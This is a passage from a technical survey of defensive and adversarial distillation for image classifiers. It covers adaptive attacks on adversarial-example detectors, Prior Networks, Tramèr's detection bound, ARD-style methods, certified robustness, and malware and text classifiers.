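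Carlini and Wagner included both measures in their 2017 test of ten detectors, and found much less evidence that adversarial images are unusual. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial examples from their L2 attack had a higher density than the original images. Feinman and colleagues had found a lower density for 92% of images under the L0 attack, so whether the density rises or falls seems to depend on the attack. Grosse and colleagues' batch test had recognised batches of 50 FGSM digits, but it failed to distinguish 10,000 CIFAR-10 images altered by the L2 attack from natural ones.

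Another detector relied on adversarial digits varying in directions in which natural MNIST digits hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this difference on MNIST but found no such difference on CIFAR-10. The difference on MNIST has a trivial cause. These directions mostly correspond to pixels at the edge of the image, which are almost always exactly zero in MNIST and which attacks tend to brighten slightly. An attacker can avoid creating this difference by leaving those pixels unchanged.

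### How an attacker lowers dropout uncertainty

The dropout detector did best of the ten overall. In Carlini and Wagner's version, the defender runs an image through the network L = 30 times with dropout on and computes

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\lVert F_r(x)\rVert^2 - \Big\lVert \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\Big\rVert^2$$

where $F_r(x)$ are the output probabilities on pass r. This is the variance of each class probability, summed over classes. On MNIST the detector rejected an image if U exceeded 0.02, which is a strict limit. Suppose 29 passes are certain of one class and a single pass is certain of another. Then U is 1 − (29/30)² − (1/30)² = 0.064, three times the limit. The attacker has to make practically every pass agree on the wrong class.

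With this limit, the detector caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples on MNIST and rejected fewer than 1% of ordinary digits. It also caught 75% of examples from the stronger L2 attack on MNIST, and 95% on CIFAR-10, as long as the attacker didn't know about the detector.

Their first adaptive attack treated rejection as an extra class, with a logit that depended on U, and ran their usual attack on the combined function. It failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the resulting inputs. They traced the failure to a numerical problem. U comes from probabilities, which vary by several orders of magnitude, so no single constant c could balance the attack's loss against the size of the perturbation.

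They then replaced the loss. The attacker samples K copies of the network, each with different units switched off, and minimises $\sum_{j=1}^{K} f_j(x')$, where $f_j$ is their usual attack function f computed on the logits of copy j. The new loss has no uncertainty term, but if every sampled copy assigns $x'$ to the target class, new dropout passes will probably do the same, which lowers the variance. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

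The attack did need larger perturbations. On MNIST their average L2 size rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is large enough for people to begin to notice the change. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the change was still imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner considered this defence the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken, and they thought randomisation was the most promising direction for further work.

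Their explanation for the extra distortion, which is important for distillation, is that the attacker doesn't know which units the defender will switch off, so the example must fool networks the attacker has never seen. This is almost as hard as making an example transfer between models, which on CIFAR-10 takes about four times the usual distortion. The examples transferred well for the same reason. On MNIST, 90% also fooled a separately trained model, and 98% did when the average distortion rose to 4.23.

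A distilled student doesn't have the randomness of dropout. It predicts the uncertainty in one fixed pass, so an attacker can compute exact gradients for both the class and the uncertainty. Distillation may therefore remove most of what made dropout uncertainty hard to attack. Running the same attack on a dropout network and on its student would test this.

### Training a network to flag attacks

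Another option is to specify during training which inputs the network should be uncertain about. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) uses both natural images and FGSM examples to train Prior Networks, which output the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution over predictions. The network is trained to classify the FGSM examples correctly but also to be uncertain about them. The paper's example settings give the following targets for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

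| Input | Target α | Sum of α | Average probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 101 for the correct class, 1 for the others | 110 | 0.92 |
| Adversarial | 2 for the correct class, 1 for the others | 11 | 0.18 |

On an adversarial image, the correct class should still have the highest probability, at 0.18 against 0.09 for each of the others, but the predictions should be widely spread.

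They also reversed the direction of the KL divergence in the loss, so that ambiguous images wouldn't look like attacks. Suppose people label a blurry image "cat" half the time and "dog" the other half. In the original direction, the loss trains the network to match a mixture with one peak at each class. A single Dirichlet can't match both peaks, so it spreads out, and the network appears to lack knowledge. With the direction reversed, the effective target is the average of the two α vectors, which is 51 for each of the two classes and 1 for the rest. The network can then indicate with confidence that the image is ambiguous.

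Malinin and Gales argue that this makes evasion harder because the attacker must control the overall level of the logits, which sets the sum of α, as well as the differences between them. The argument is reasonable, but the number of constraints is weak evidence of difficulty, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values to adjust and the network has only ten logits to control. The difficulty depends on how much the attacker has to change the image.

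The test used an iterative attack designed to leave the uncertainty unchanged. The attack takes the network's probabilities for the original image, swaps the two highest, and alters the image until the network outputs the swapped probabilities. If the original prediction was 0.90 for cat and 0.08 for dog, the attack aims for 0.08 and 0.90, which has the same predictive entropy. Swapping the entries of α instead would also preserve the knowledge uncertainty, but that objective was harder to optimise and produced weaker attacks. The reported results therefore come from an attack that doesn't directly control the sum of α, although the detector uses knowledge uncertainty. An attacker also doesn't need an exact swap, so an attack that aimed only to make a wrong class the most likely and keep the uncertainty below the rejection threshold might do better.

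The joint success rate counts an attack only if it changes the predicted class and evades detection. The detection threshold is set so that the rate of undetected successes equals the rate of false alarms on natural images, which makes 0.5 the worst possible result for the defender. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 30 (out of 255), the joint success rate reached 0.5 for an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, with or without dropout. It was 0.25 for the Prior Network after 1,000 attack steps. The improvement was smaller on CIFAR-100. Attacks built on a separately trained copy of the Prior Network failed entirely.

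A joint success rate of 0.25 is poor for a security filter, since the defender rejects a quarter of legitimate images and misses a quarter of the attacks. Malinin and Gales claim only that a successful attack takes much more computation, and they say they had not tried adaptive versions of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. It's somewhat surprising that training on single-step FGSM examples worked this well, because Mądry and colleagues found that such training can leave a network with no robustness to PGD.

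### Distilled uncertainty under attack

In all these experiments, the uncertainty came from the original network or from targets an engineer chose. The experiments help show whether a teacher has useful uncertainty to pass on. But a student may behave quite differently from its teacher on adversarial inputs, because distillation usually matches the two only on training inputs.

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) ran a more direct test in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, attacking four kinds of network that output Dirichlet distributions. One was a student trained by the method of Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales to learn the spread of predictions from an ensemble of five networks. The table shows how the experiments differ.

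| Experiment | Source of the uncertainty | Distilled? | Did the attack target it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and McDaniel | Outlier probability from a teacher's dropout variance | Yes | No |
| Feinman and colleagues | Dropout variance | No | No |
| Carlini and Wagner | Dropout variance | No | Yes |
| Malinin and Gales | Prior Network with targets set by hand | No | Partly |
| Kopetzki and colleagues, one network | Student of an ensemble | Yes | Yes, in some tests |
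| Kopetzki and colleagues, three networks | Other Dirichlet networks | No | Yes, in some tests |

They first ran PGD in the usual way, to cause a wrong prediction, and ignored the uncertainty. They used differential entropy, which is high when the Dirichlet is spread out, to detect the attack. The next table shows the distilled student's detection scores, measured as the area under the precision-recall curve. With equal numbers of altered and original images, random guessing would score 50. The lowest possible score is about 31, which occurs when every altered image looks more certain than every original.

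| L2 size of the change | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 detection | MNIST accuracy (%) | MNIST detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.9 | 55.8 | 99.1 | 53.4 |
| 0.5 | 20.5 | 57.3 | 97.5 | 68.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 38.7 | 91.6 | 83.9 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 32.3 | 48.8 | 96.0 |
| 4.0 | 0.0 | 31.4 | 0.2 | 86.3 |

On MNIST, larger changes to the input mostly make the student more uncertain, much as Papernot and McDaniel hoped. On CIFAR-10, the detector is barely better than guessing for small changes and almost always wrong for large ones. Someone who tested only on MNIST could easily conclude that transferred uncertainty exposes adversarial inputs.

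This may happen because the student computes its Dirichlet parameters as $\alpha_c = e^{z_c}$, so raising any logit raises the sum of α, which usually makes the network more certain. Suppose an attack on a two-class student changes its logits from (4, 2) to (2, 5). The sum of α rises from 62 to 156. PGD searches for an input that makes the wrong answer as probable as possible. The most direct way to do this is to raise that answer's logit, which also lowers the student's uncertainty even though the attack doesn't target it.

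A weaker attack would have hidden the problem. With FGSM at size 4.0 on CIFAR-10, the student's detection score was 76.5 instead of 31.4.

Kopetzki and colleagues then attacked the uncertainty. They measured how well it separated CIFAR-10 images from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs that the student had not seen. Without an attack, a random SVHN image had an 87.0% chance of getting a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 image. When PGD altered the CIFAR-10 images to look unfamiliar, the figure fell to 63.6% at an L2 size of 0.2 and 29.3% at 0.5. When it altered the SVHN images to look familiar, the figures were 66.1% and 26.2%. Both sizes are well below the L2 size of 1.7 that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows. Someone who wants to disrupt a system could use the attack on CIFAR-10 images to make it reject legitimate inputs without changing any predicted class.

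Adversarial training did not solve this. To check it without relying on another attack, they used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and gives a radius within which the majority answer provably can't change. After the student had trained against uncertainty attacks, smoothing at a noise level of 0.5 certified 100% of unfamiliar images as unfamiliar but none of the familiar images as familiar. The smoothed detector was useless because it rejected everything. Training with random noise gave a better balance. At a noise level of 0.1, correct certification rose from 63.7% to 68.6% for familiar images and from 27.9% to 86.3% for unfamiliar ones. Even so, they found no training method that made the networks robust on both kinds of image at once.

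The comparison doesn't include the ensemble that taught the student, so we can't tell whether distillation lost useful uncertainty or the ensemble was just as easy to fool. The other Dirichlet networks also failed on CIFAR-10 when the detector used differential entropy, which suggests that distillation isn't the main problem. The ensemble was also small, with five networks compared with 100 in the original experiments on this method. Testing the teacher and student on the same adversarial images would be more informative.

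Kopetzki and colleagues also question whether a network should be highly uncertain about adversarial inputs. An altered photograph of a frog still shows a frog, and a person would classify it without hesitation. They argue that a network should ideally do the same, in which case there would be nothing to detect.

### Why an outlier class does not make the problem much easier

Allowing a model to reject suspicious inputs instead of classifying them correctly helps less than one might expect. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that, with unlimited computation, it at most doubles the size of the perturbation a defense can withstand.

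The proof concerns any classifier with an option to reject. Such a detector is robust on an image at distance ε if it classifies the original correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. Rejecting the original counts as an error, so a detector can't succeed by rejecting everything. Given a detector of this kind, Tramèr builds an ordinary classifier, which never rejects, in two steps:

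1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts, return its answer.
2. If it rejects, search for any input within ε/2 that the detector accepts, and return the answer for that input. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved an image by at most ε/2 and the detector rejects the result. The search will always find an accepted input within ε/2 of the altered image, because the original image is one. If it finds a different input, that input is at most ε from the original. The detector is robust up to ε and has accepted this input, so its answer must be correct. The new classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every image where the detector was robust at ε.

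The idea is similar to error-correcting codes, in which a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 becomes a detector robust at ε if it rejects any input that has a differently classified input within ε/2. However, this detector also rejects natural images too close to a decision boundary, so its accuracy on unaltered images may be no better than the classifier's robust accuracy.

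The construction doesn't give a practical classifier, because for a deep network the search in step 2 is an optimisation problem that nobody knows how to solve reliably. Tramèr argues that the result is surprising even though it assumes unlimited computation, because a lack of data seems to limit current robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images but fails on new ones. The construction needs no extra training data, and it uses the extra computation only after training. Researchers don't know how to use more computation to get much more robust classifiers, though nobody has proved that it can't help.

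The result can be used to check claims about detectors. At the time, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data had a robust accuracy of about 79% at an L∞ budget of 4/255. A claim that a detector reaches 90% at 8/255 implies a classifier that reaches 90% at 4/255, so it deserves as much suspicion as a claim to have built that classifier. Tramèr converted the claims for 14 published detectors in this way, and 12 implied classifiers far better than the best known. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to reach 75% at an L2 size of 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at half that size. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. Two defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theory much better. A certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

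The outlier class in extended defensive distillation is such a rejection option, and so is any threshold on a student's uncertainty. If a student with an outlier class, trained without adversarial examples, were 80% robust on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, then, ignoring computation, ordinary training images and a teacher's dropout variance would be enough to match the best adversarially trained classifier at 4/255. That seems unlikely, so a report of such a result would need a very strong evaluation. Good detection on MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.5 would be less surprising, because a known classifier already had 94% robust accuracy at 0.25.

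The dropout result looks less impressive next to adversarial training, which seems to give about as much protection without rejecting any inputs. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison was 66% robust at an L2 size of 0.85 and 36% robust at 1.35, so an attacker needed a change between those sizes to fool it on half of the images. Carlini and Wagner needed an average change of 1.1 to fool the dropout detector. The two results are only roughly comparable because the attacks and networks differ.

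## Distilling robustness from an adversarially trained teacher

Defensive distillation relied on soft labels alone to make a student robust. Adversarial distillation, which Micah Goldblum and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains the student on adversarial examples and uses a robust teacher's outputs as the labels. Most of the robustness comes from the adversarial examples. In comparisons on CIFAR-10, a suitable teacher usually raises the student's accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.5 to 6 percentage points over the same student trained without a teacher, but some teachers lower it. Distillation also helps a little when the goal is to prove robustness mathematically.

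### The objective

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, called their method ARD. With t for the teacher's probabilities, s for the student's and the temperature T as a superscript, the student minimises the average of

$$(1-\lambda)\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(t^{(T)}(x)\,\|\,s^{(T)}(x+\delta)\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\, s^{(T)}(x)\big)$$

The perturbation δ comes from a PGD attack on the student that doesn't use the teacher. At each training iteration, the attack takes ten steps of size 2/255 to raise the student's loss on the true class, within an L∞ bound of 8/255.

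The first term trains the student to give the altered image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the original. If the teacher's output for a photograph of a frog is 0.8 for "frog" and 0.15 for "cat", the student should output the same numbers however the attacker alters the photograph. The teacher runs only on original images, so the defender can compute all its outputs before training the student.

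The second term is the ordinary training loss on unaltered images. It raises accuracy on them but lowers robustness somewhat, and Goldblum and colleagues mostly set λ to 0.

ARD uses a temperature of 30 on CIFAR-10. This doesn't inflate the logits as defensive distillation does, because the ARD teacher is trained at a temperature of 1.

### How much the teacher contributes

Goldblum and colleagues compared ARD with ordinary distillation on unaltered images. The student was MobileNetV2, a small network for phones. Two of the three teachers were ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, and the third was a WideResNet with 20 times as many parameters as the student. The WideResNet was trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises a network when its predictions differ between the original image and the altered one. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, in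 per cent.

| Teacher | Teacher itself | Student, ordinary distillation | Student, ARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.6 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 44.5 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| WideResNet, TRADES | 56.6 | 21.7 | 50.4 |

The same student reached 46.9% with adversarial training and no teacher. ARD with a non-robust teacher made it almost as robust, which suggests that most of the robustness comes from the adversarial examples. Replacing that teacher with a robust ResNet-18 added 5.6 points, which put the student 3.3 points above adversarial training without a teacher.

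Ordinary distillation from a robust teacher does not reliably produce a robust student. It preserved most of the robustness of the adversarially trained ResNet-18, but another adversarially trained WideResNet with 45.8% robust accuracy produced a student with only 5.5%. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports a similar failure under AutoAttack, even though the teacher and student had the same architecture. The teacher scored 42.5% at 8/255, while the student trained to match it only on unaltered images scored 0.5%.

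The teacher need not be larger than the student. When Goldblum and colleagues distilled an adversarially trained ResNet-18 into a new ResNet-18, robust accuracy rose from 44.5% to 51.2%, and accuracy on unaltered images from 76.5% to 79.5%. On CIFAR-100, ARD raised MobileNetV2's robust accuracy from 22.8% to 27.6%, close to the 28.4% of its WideResNet teacher. Training took about 41 hours with or without the teacher. These robust accuracies were measured against PGD attacks, and the gains are often smaller under AutoAttack.

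### Changing the labels and the attack

Later methods change what the attack maximises and which image the teacher sees.

RSLAD (2021) replaces the true class with the teacher's probabilities everywhere in the student's training. Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025), in *ProARD*, write its loss as

$$(1-a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(t(x)\,\|\,s(x)\big) + a\,\mathrm{KL}\big(t(x)\,\|\,s(x+\delta)\big)$$

The attack chooses δ to maximise the second divergence, which moves the student's output as far as possible from the teacher's output on the original image. When Goldblum and colleagues tried the two changes separately in earlier work, this kind of attack lowered accuracy on unaltered images without improving robustness, and the extra term for unaltered images sharply reduced robustness. RSLAD nevertheless beats ARD in the later AutoAttack comparisons below.

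AdaAD (2023) runs the teacher on the altered image. Its attack maximises KL(t(x+δ) ‖ s(x+δ)) to find the point where the teacher's and student's outputs differ most, and the student is trained to match the teacher there. Suppose the teacher gives "frog" a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the altered one. ARD trains the student to output 0.9 on the altered image, while AdaAD trains it to output 0.6. The student therefore learns how the teacher's confidence changes around each image, but it can also learn the teacher's mistakes. If both models give the same wrong probabilities at some point, the divergence there is zero and nothing corrects the error.

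AdaAD also takes more computation, because every attack step needs a gradient through the teacher. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) approximates the teacher near each image with a linear function. This needs only one such gradient and makes the attack nearly four times as fast.

Indirect gradient matching (IGDM, 2025) adds a term to another method's loss, usually AdaAD's. The term compares how much the teacher's and student's logits change between x − δ and x + δ. For a nearly linear network, this change is about twice the product of the gradient and δ, so matching the changes also matches the gradients in the direction of the attack. Suppose the teacher's logit for "frog" falls from 5 to 3 between those points, while the student's falls from 9 to 3. The logits are equal at x + δ, but the student's changes three times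 as much, and IGDM penalises this difference.

The table also includes Introspective Adversarial Distillation (IAD), which weights the losses differently for each image.

| Method | What the attack maximises | Image the teacher sees | What the student learns to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | Student's loss on the true class | Original | Teacher's class probabilities |
| RSLAD | Divergence between the student on the altered image and the teacher on the original | Original | Teacher's class probabilities, on both images |
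| IAD, first version | Student's loss on the true class | Original for the label, altered for the weight | Teacher's class probabilities and the student's own |
| AdaAD | Divergence between student and teacher on the altered image | Altered | Teacher's class probabilities |
| IGDM with AdaAD | As in AdaAD | x + δ and x − δ | Teacher's class probabilities and, indirectly, its gradients |

All five methods transfer some uncertainty, because the teacher's class probabilities determine its predictive entropy. None of them transfers knowledge uncertainty, because the teacher is a single network that gives one probability vector per image.

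### Weighting the teacher by its reliability

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, noticed that a robust teacher becomes less reliable as the student improves. The student's adversarial examples get harder during training, and the teacher was not trained on them. On CIFAR-10, the teacher's accuracy on these examples fell steadily.

They distinguish three cases. If the teacher classifies both the original and the altered image correctly, the student should rely fully on the teacher's output. If the teacher is right only on the original, the student should rely partly on the teacher's output and also use its own output as a label. If the teacher is wrong on both, the student should rely on its own output. They argue that a teacher can't be wrong on the original but right on the altered image, because an attack only makes predictions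 worse. But this attack targets the student, so the teacher could still get only the altered image right by chance.

IAD replaces the three cases with a continuous weight. If $t_y(x+\delta)$ is the teacher's probability for the true class on the altered image, then

$$\alpha = t_y(x+\delta)^{\beta}$$

and, with the settings they used on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the loss of the first version (IAD-I) is

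$$\mathrm{KL}\big(t(x)\,\|\,s(x+\delta)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(s(x)\,\|\,s(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term comes from ARD. The second trains the student to give the altered image the same output as the original, much like the penalty in TRADES. Zhu and colleagues set β to 0.1. They kept α at 1 for the first 60 of 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 data, because the student's own output is a poor label early in training.

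| Teacher's probability for the true class | α | Weight on the student's own output | The same weight if β were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.99 |

Suppose there are two classes, frog and cat, and the altered image shows a frog. The teacher gives "frog" a probability of 0.8 on the original image and 0.2 on the altered one, while the student gives it 0.7 and 0.4. The divergence between the teacher's output on the original and the student's output on the altered image is 0.335. The divergence between the student's own outputs on the two images is 0.184. With a weight of 0.15 on the second divergence, the loss is 0.335 + 0.15 × 0.184, or about 0.36. Although the attack badly fools the teacher, over 90% of the loss still comes from matching the teacher's output on the original image.

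IAD-I never reduces the weight on the teacher, even when the teacher misclassifies the original image. A table in the paper's appendix gives different weights, but the paper's algorithm and description of the experiments match this account. IAD-I also assesses the teacher by its output on the altered image but uses the teacher's output on the original image as the label. IAD-II fits the argument better because its robust teacher labels the altered image and α multiplies that teacher's term. It also has a second teacher, trained only on ordinary images.

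Zhu and colleagues tried multiplying the teacher's term by α in IAD-I too. Robust accuracy under PGD fell slightly, from 52.1% to 51.8%. Giving the student's own output a constant weight of 1 for every image raised robust accuracy to 54.1% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 82.1% to 80.0%. In runs without the warm-up period, robust accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 48.3% and 48.7% as β varied from 0.01 to 1. IAD's gain therefore seems to come mostly from rewarding consistent predictions, and less from judging how far to trust the teacher on each image.

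The gain in robust accuracy under AutoAttack is modest. In the main tests, teacher and student were both ResNet-18, so the teacher's own score shows what the student could reach without distillation.

| Dataset and teacher | No distillation | ARD | IAD-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 46.70 | 48.05 | 48.66 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 49.47 | 49.92 | 50.17 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 21.55 | 23.34 | 23.66 |
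| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 23.46 | 25.36 | 25.84 |

### Recent scores under AutoAttack

Lee and Chung compared the methods by distilling much larger teachers from the RobustBench leaderboard into a ResNet-18 student. The next table shows robust accuracy at 8/255, with each teacher's own score in the column heading. Their own method, SAAD, builds on AdaAD and IGDM and gives more weight to images on which the teacher's output has high entropy after the attack.

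| Method | CIFAR-10, teacher 57.7 | CIFAR-10, teacher 73.7 | CIFAR-100, teacher 42.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 40.85 | 40.85 | 18.66 |
| TRADES, no teacher | 46.46 | 46.46 | 22.32 |
| ARD | 48.78 | 41.66 | 20.84 |
| IAD | 48.67 | 41.80 | 21.00 |
| RSLAD | 50.58 | 44.42 | 22.66 |
| AdaAD | 52.43 | 44.55 | 23.15 |
| IGDM with AdaAD | 52.55 | 44.94 | 24.81 |
| SAAD | 52.69 | 50.34 | 27.58 |

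With the first teacher, every method beats TRADES, which uses no teacher, and AdaAD and IGDM beat it by about six points. With the much more robust second teacher, every method except SAAD does worse than TRADES. Lee and Chung link this to the second teacher's overconfidence on altered images. SAAD also averages the student's weights over the later part of training, which may explain some of its lead.

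The gain also depends on the baseline. Adversarial training without a teacher gave ResNet-18 a robust accuracy of 40.85% in Lee and Chung's experiments but 46.70% in Zhu and colleagues'. ARD improved on this by almost eight points with Lee and Chung's first teacher, but by only 1.35 points in Zhu and colleagues' comparison. Part of the difference may come from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test data late in training while still rising on training data. Zhu and colleagues kept the version of each network that scored best under PGD on test data.

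Melis and colleagues found even less benefit with a seven-layer network as both teacher and student. Matching the teacher's probabilities as in ARD raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 72.4% to 73.6% at a budget of 2/255, but lowered it from 42.5% to 41.6% at 8/255.

### Two teachers, and features as well as probabilities

Robust networks are usually less accurate on unaltered images, so some methods add a second teacher to reduce this loss. In B-MTARD (2024), an ordinary teacher labels the unaltered images and a robust teacher labels the altered ones. During training, the method raises a teacher's temperature slightly when its output has lower entropy than the student's, and lowers it when the entropy is higher. This makes the labels about as uncertain as the student's own predictions, which removes much of the information in the teacher's overall level of confidence.

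Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, also use two teachers but transfer features (the activations of a network's intermediate layers). They build on Information Bottleneck Distillation (IBD), in which the student matches one robust teacher's probabilities and its features on altered images. Their Joint Distillation adds an ordinary teacher's probabilities and features on the original images. In the table, "clean" is accuracy on unaltered images and AA is robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

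| Method | Teachers | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AA | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None | 83.40 | 47.76 | 56.21 | 25.48 |
| TRADES | None | 83.51 | 49.75 | 57.37 | 24.94 |
| RSLAD | Robust | 83.40 | 51.49 | 58.05 | 28.39 |
| IBD | Robust | 83.62 | 51.78 | 58.28 | 29.04 |
| B-MTARD | Robust and ordinary | 89.52 | 45.12 | 65.25 | 23.06 |
| Joint Distillation | Robust and ordinary | 84.02 | 51.89 | 59.45 | 28.79 |

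B-MTARD is about six points more accurate than the others on unaltered images, but less robust than networks trained without a teacher. When Takahashi and colleagues added B-MTARD's balancing rules to Joint Distillation on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.8% and robust accuracy fell from 51.9% to 47.1%. The rules seem to shift the balance towards clean accuracy rather than remove its conflict with robustness.

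Matching the teacher's features as well as its probabilities adds little robustness in these comparisons. IBD beats RSLAD by 0.3 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and by about 0.7 on CIFAR-100. Joint Distillation improves clean accuracy by another 0.4 and 1.2 points, but takes about 1.5 times as long to train as IBD. Its extra teacher also helps less when the student is small. With a student of about one million parameters, Joint Distillation reaches 43.6% robust accuracy, compared with 44.3% for IBD.

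### Certified robustness

All the scores so far are empirical, so a better attack could lower them. A certified score is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which a program called a verifier has proved that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. New attacks can't lower this score, but it may be too low because the verifier may fail to find a proof that exists. The true robust accuracy is between the certified score and the empirical one.

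Melis and colleagues measured 42.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for one adversarially trained teacher on CIFAR-10. The verifier could not certify any of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds per image. This shows only that the teacher's robustness is hard to prove, not that the teacher is vulnerable. Their distilled student had 36.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.8% certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point.

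Their method, AD-CERT, makes the student easier to verify with interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP starts with the range of values that an attacker can give each pixel and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. These ranges always include the true values but are often too wide. Suppose an input can be from 0.4 to 0.6, two units copy it, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but IBP treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Training on these ranges leads to networks in which such errors stay small.

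The student's loss, apart from some extra regularisation, is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(t(x)\,\|\,s(x+\delta)\big) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

The first term is ARD's with T = 1. The second is the cross-entropy for the worst logits that the IBP ranges allow. Melis and colleagues argue that soft labels suit this combination because they give the student a finite target. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.9 for "frog" and 0.05 for "cat", the ideal gap between those logits is ln(0.9/0.05), or about 2.9, whereas with a hard label the ideal gap has no limit.

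MTL-IBP is the closest comparison without a teacher. It combines the same IBP loss with ordinary adversarial training on hard labels. All figures are percentages.

| CIFAR-10 budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69 | 35.84 |

The teacher adds about half a point of certified accuracy, but the choice of architecture can matter much more. SortNet, a specialised network that doesn't use distillation, had already reached 40.4% at 8/255, although it does much worse than AD-CERT at 2/255.

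CC-DIST, an earlier certified method, distils the teacher's features instead of its probabilities. When Melis and colleagues trained both methods with the same teacher and settings at 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.2% of images and CC-DIST 59.8%. CC-DIST was more accurate on unaltered images. Its published certified score, with a different teacher, is 64.6%, so the advantage of probabilities over features may depend largely on the teacher.

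## Malware, network traffic and text classifiers

Researchers have tested defensive distillation on Android apps, Windows programs, botnet traffic and short texts. It seemed to help on the first three, although none of those tests used an attack adapted to the defence. On text it made almost no difference. In all of these studies, the teacher passes soft labels to the student. Searches of arXiv for uncertainty distillation in intrusion detection, distillation with uncertainty in malware detection, and distillation of text classifiers found no study that passes a measured uncertainty to a student and then attacks that student. The searches did not cover regression or image segmentation. The only known attempt to write a measured uncertainty into the labels as a defence is the MNIST experiment by Papernot and McDaniel.

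### What counts as a small change

A malware detector reads features extracted from a program, such as whether it requests camera access, and there is usually no way to turn an altered list of features back into a working program. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) therefore distinguishes attacks on the features from attacks on the program itself. This distinction is irrelevant for images, because altering an image file directly alters the pixels that the network reads. Attackers can't invert or differentiate the feature extraction, so attacks on actual program files are almost always black-box and can't use FGSM.

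The features are often binary too. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, trained networks on DREBIN, a set of 129,013 Android apps described by 545,333 yes-or-no features, of which the average app has 48. Any change to a binary feature has an L∞ size of 1, so an L∞ budget would allow either no changes or every possible change. Grosse and colleagues counted changed features instead. Their attacker could add up to 20 features but not remove any, and could edit only the manifest, which declares the app's permissions and components. These restrictions were meant to keep the app working.

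The limit of 20 is a judgement about what an attacker would do, unlike an image budget, which is a rough guess about what people can see. Other attackers may exceed the limit. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes attacks that transplant working pieces of code from benign apps into malware, and one transplant can add several features at once. Some defenders avoid the problem with a monotonic detector, whose malware score can never fall when a feature is added, so adding features doesn't help the attacker. However, *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* notes that this greatly reduces detection performance.

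Text has no agreed limit on how much an attacker may change the input either. *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (Soll, Hinz and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a news item about a film on a high school debate team, where replacing "team" with "eventing" changed the network's answer from Entertainment to Sports. Readers would still understand the item, though they would probably notice the odd word. Inserting "not" into a film review also changes only one word, but it can reverse the meaning.

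Adversarial distillation also has a problem here, because its students train on PGD examples. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) found that gradient-based adversarial training did little against attackers who modify real programs. It attributes this to gradient steps often producing invalid features or changes that no attacker would want to make. A student would need to train on adversarial examples built from valid edits.

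### Which steps carry over

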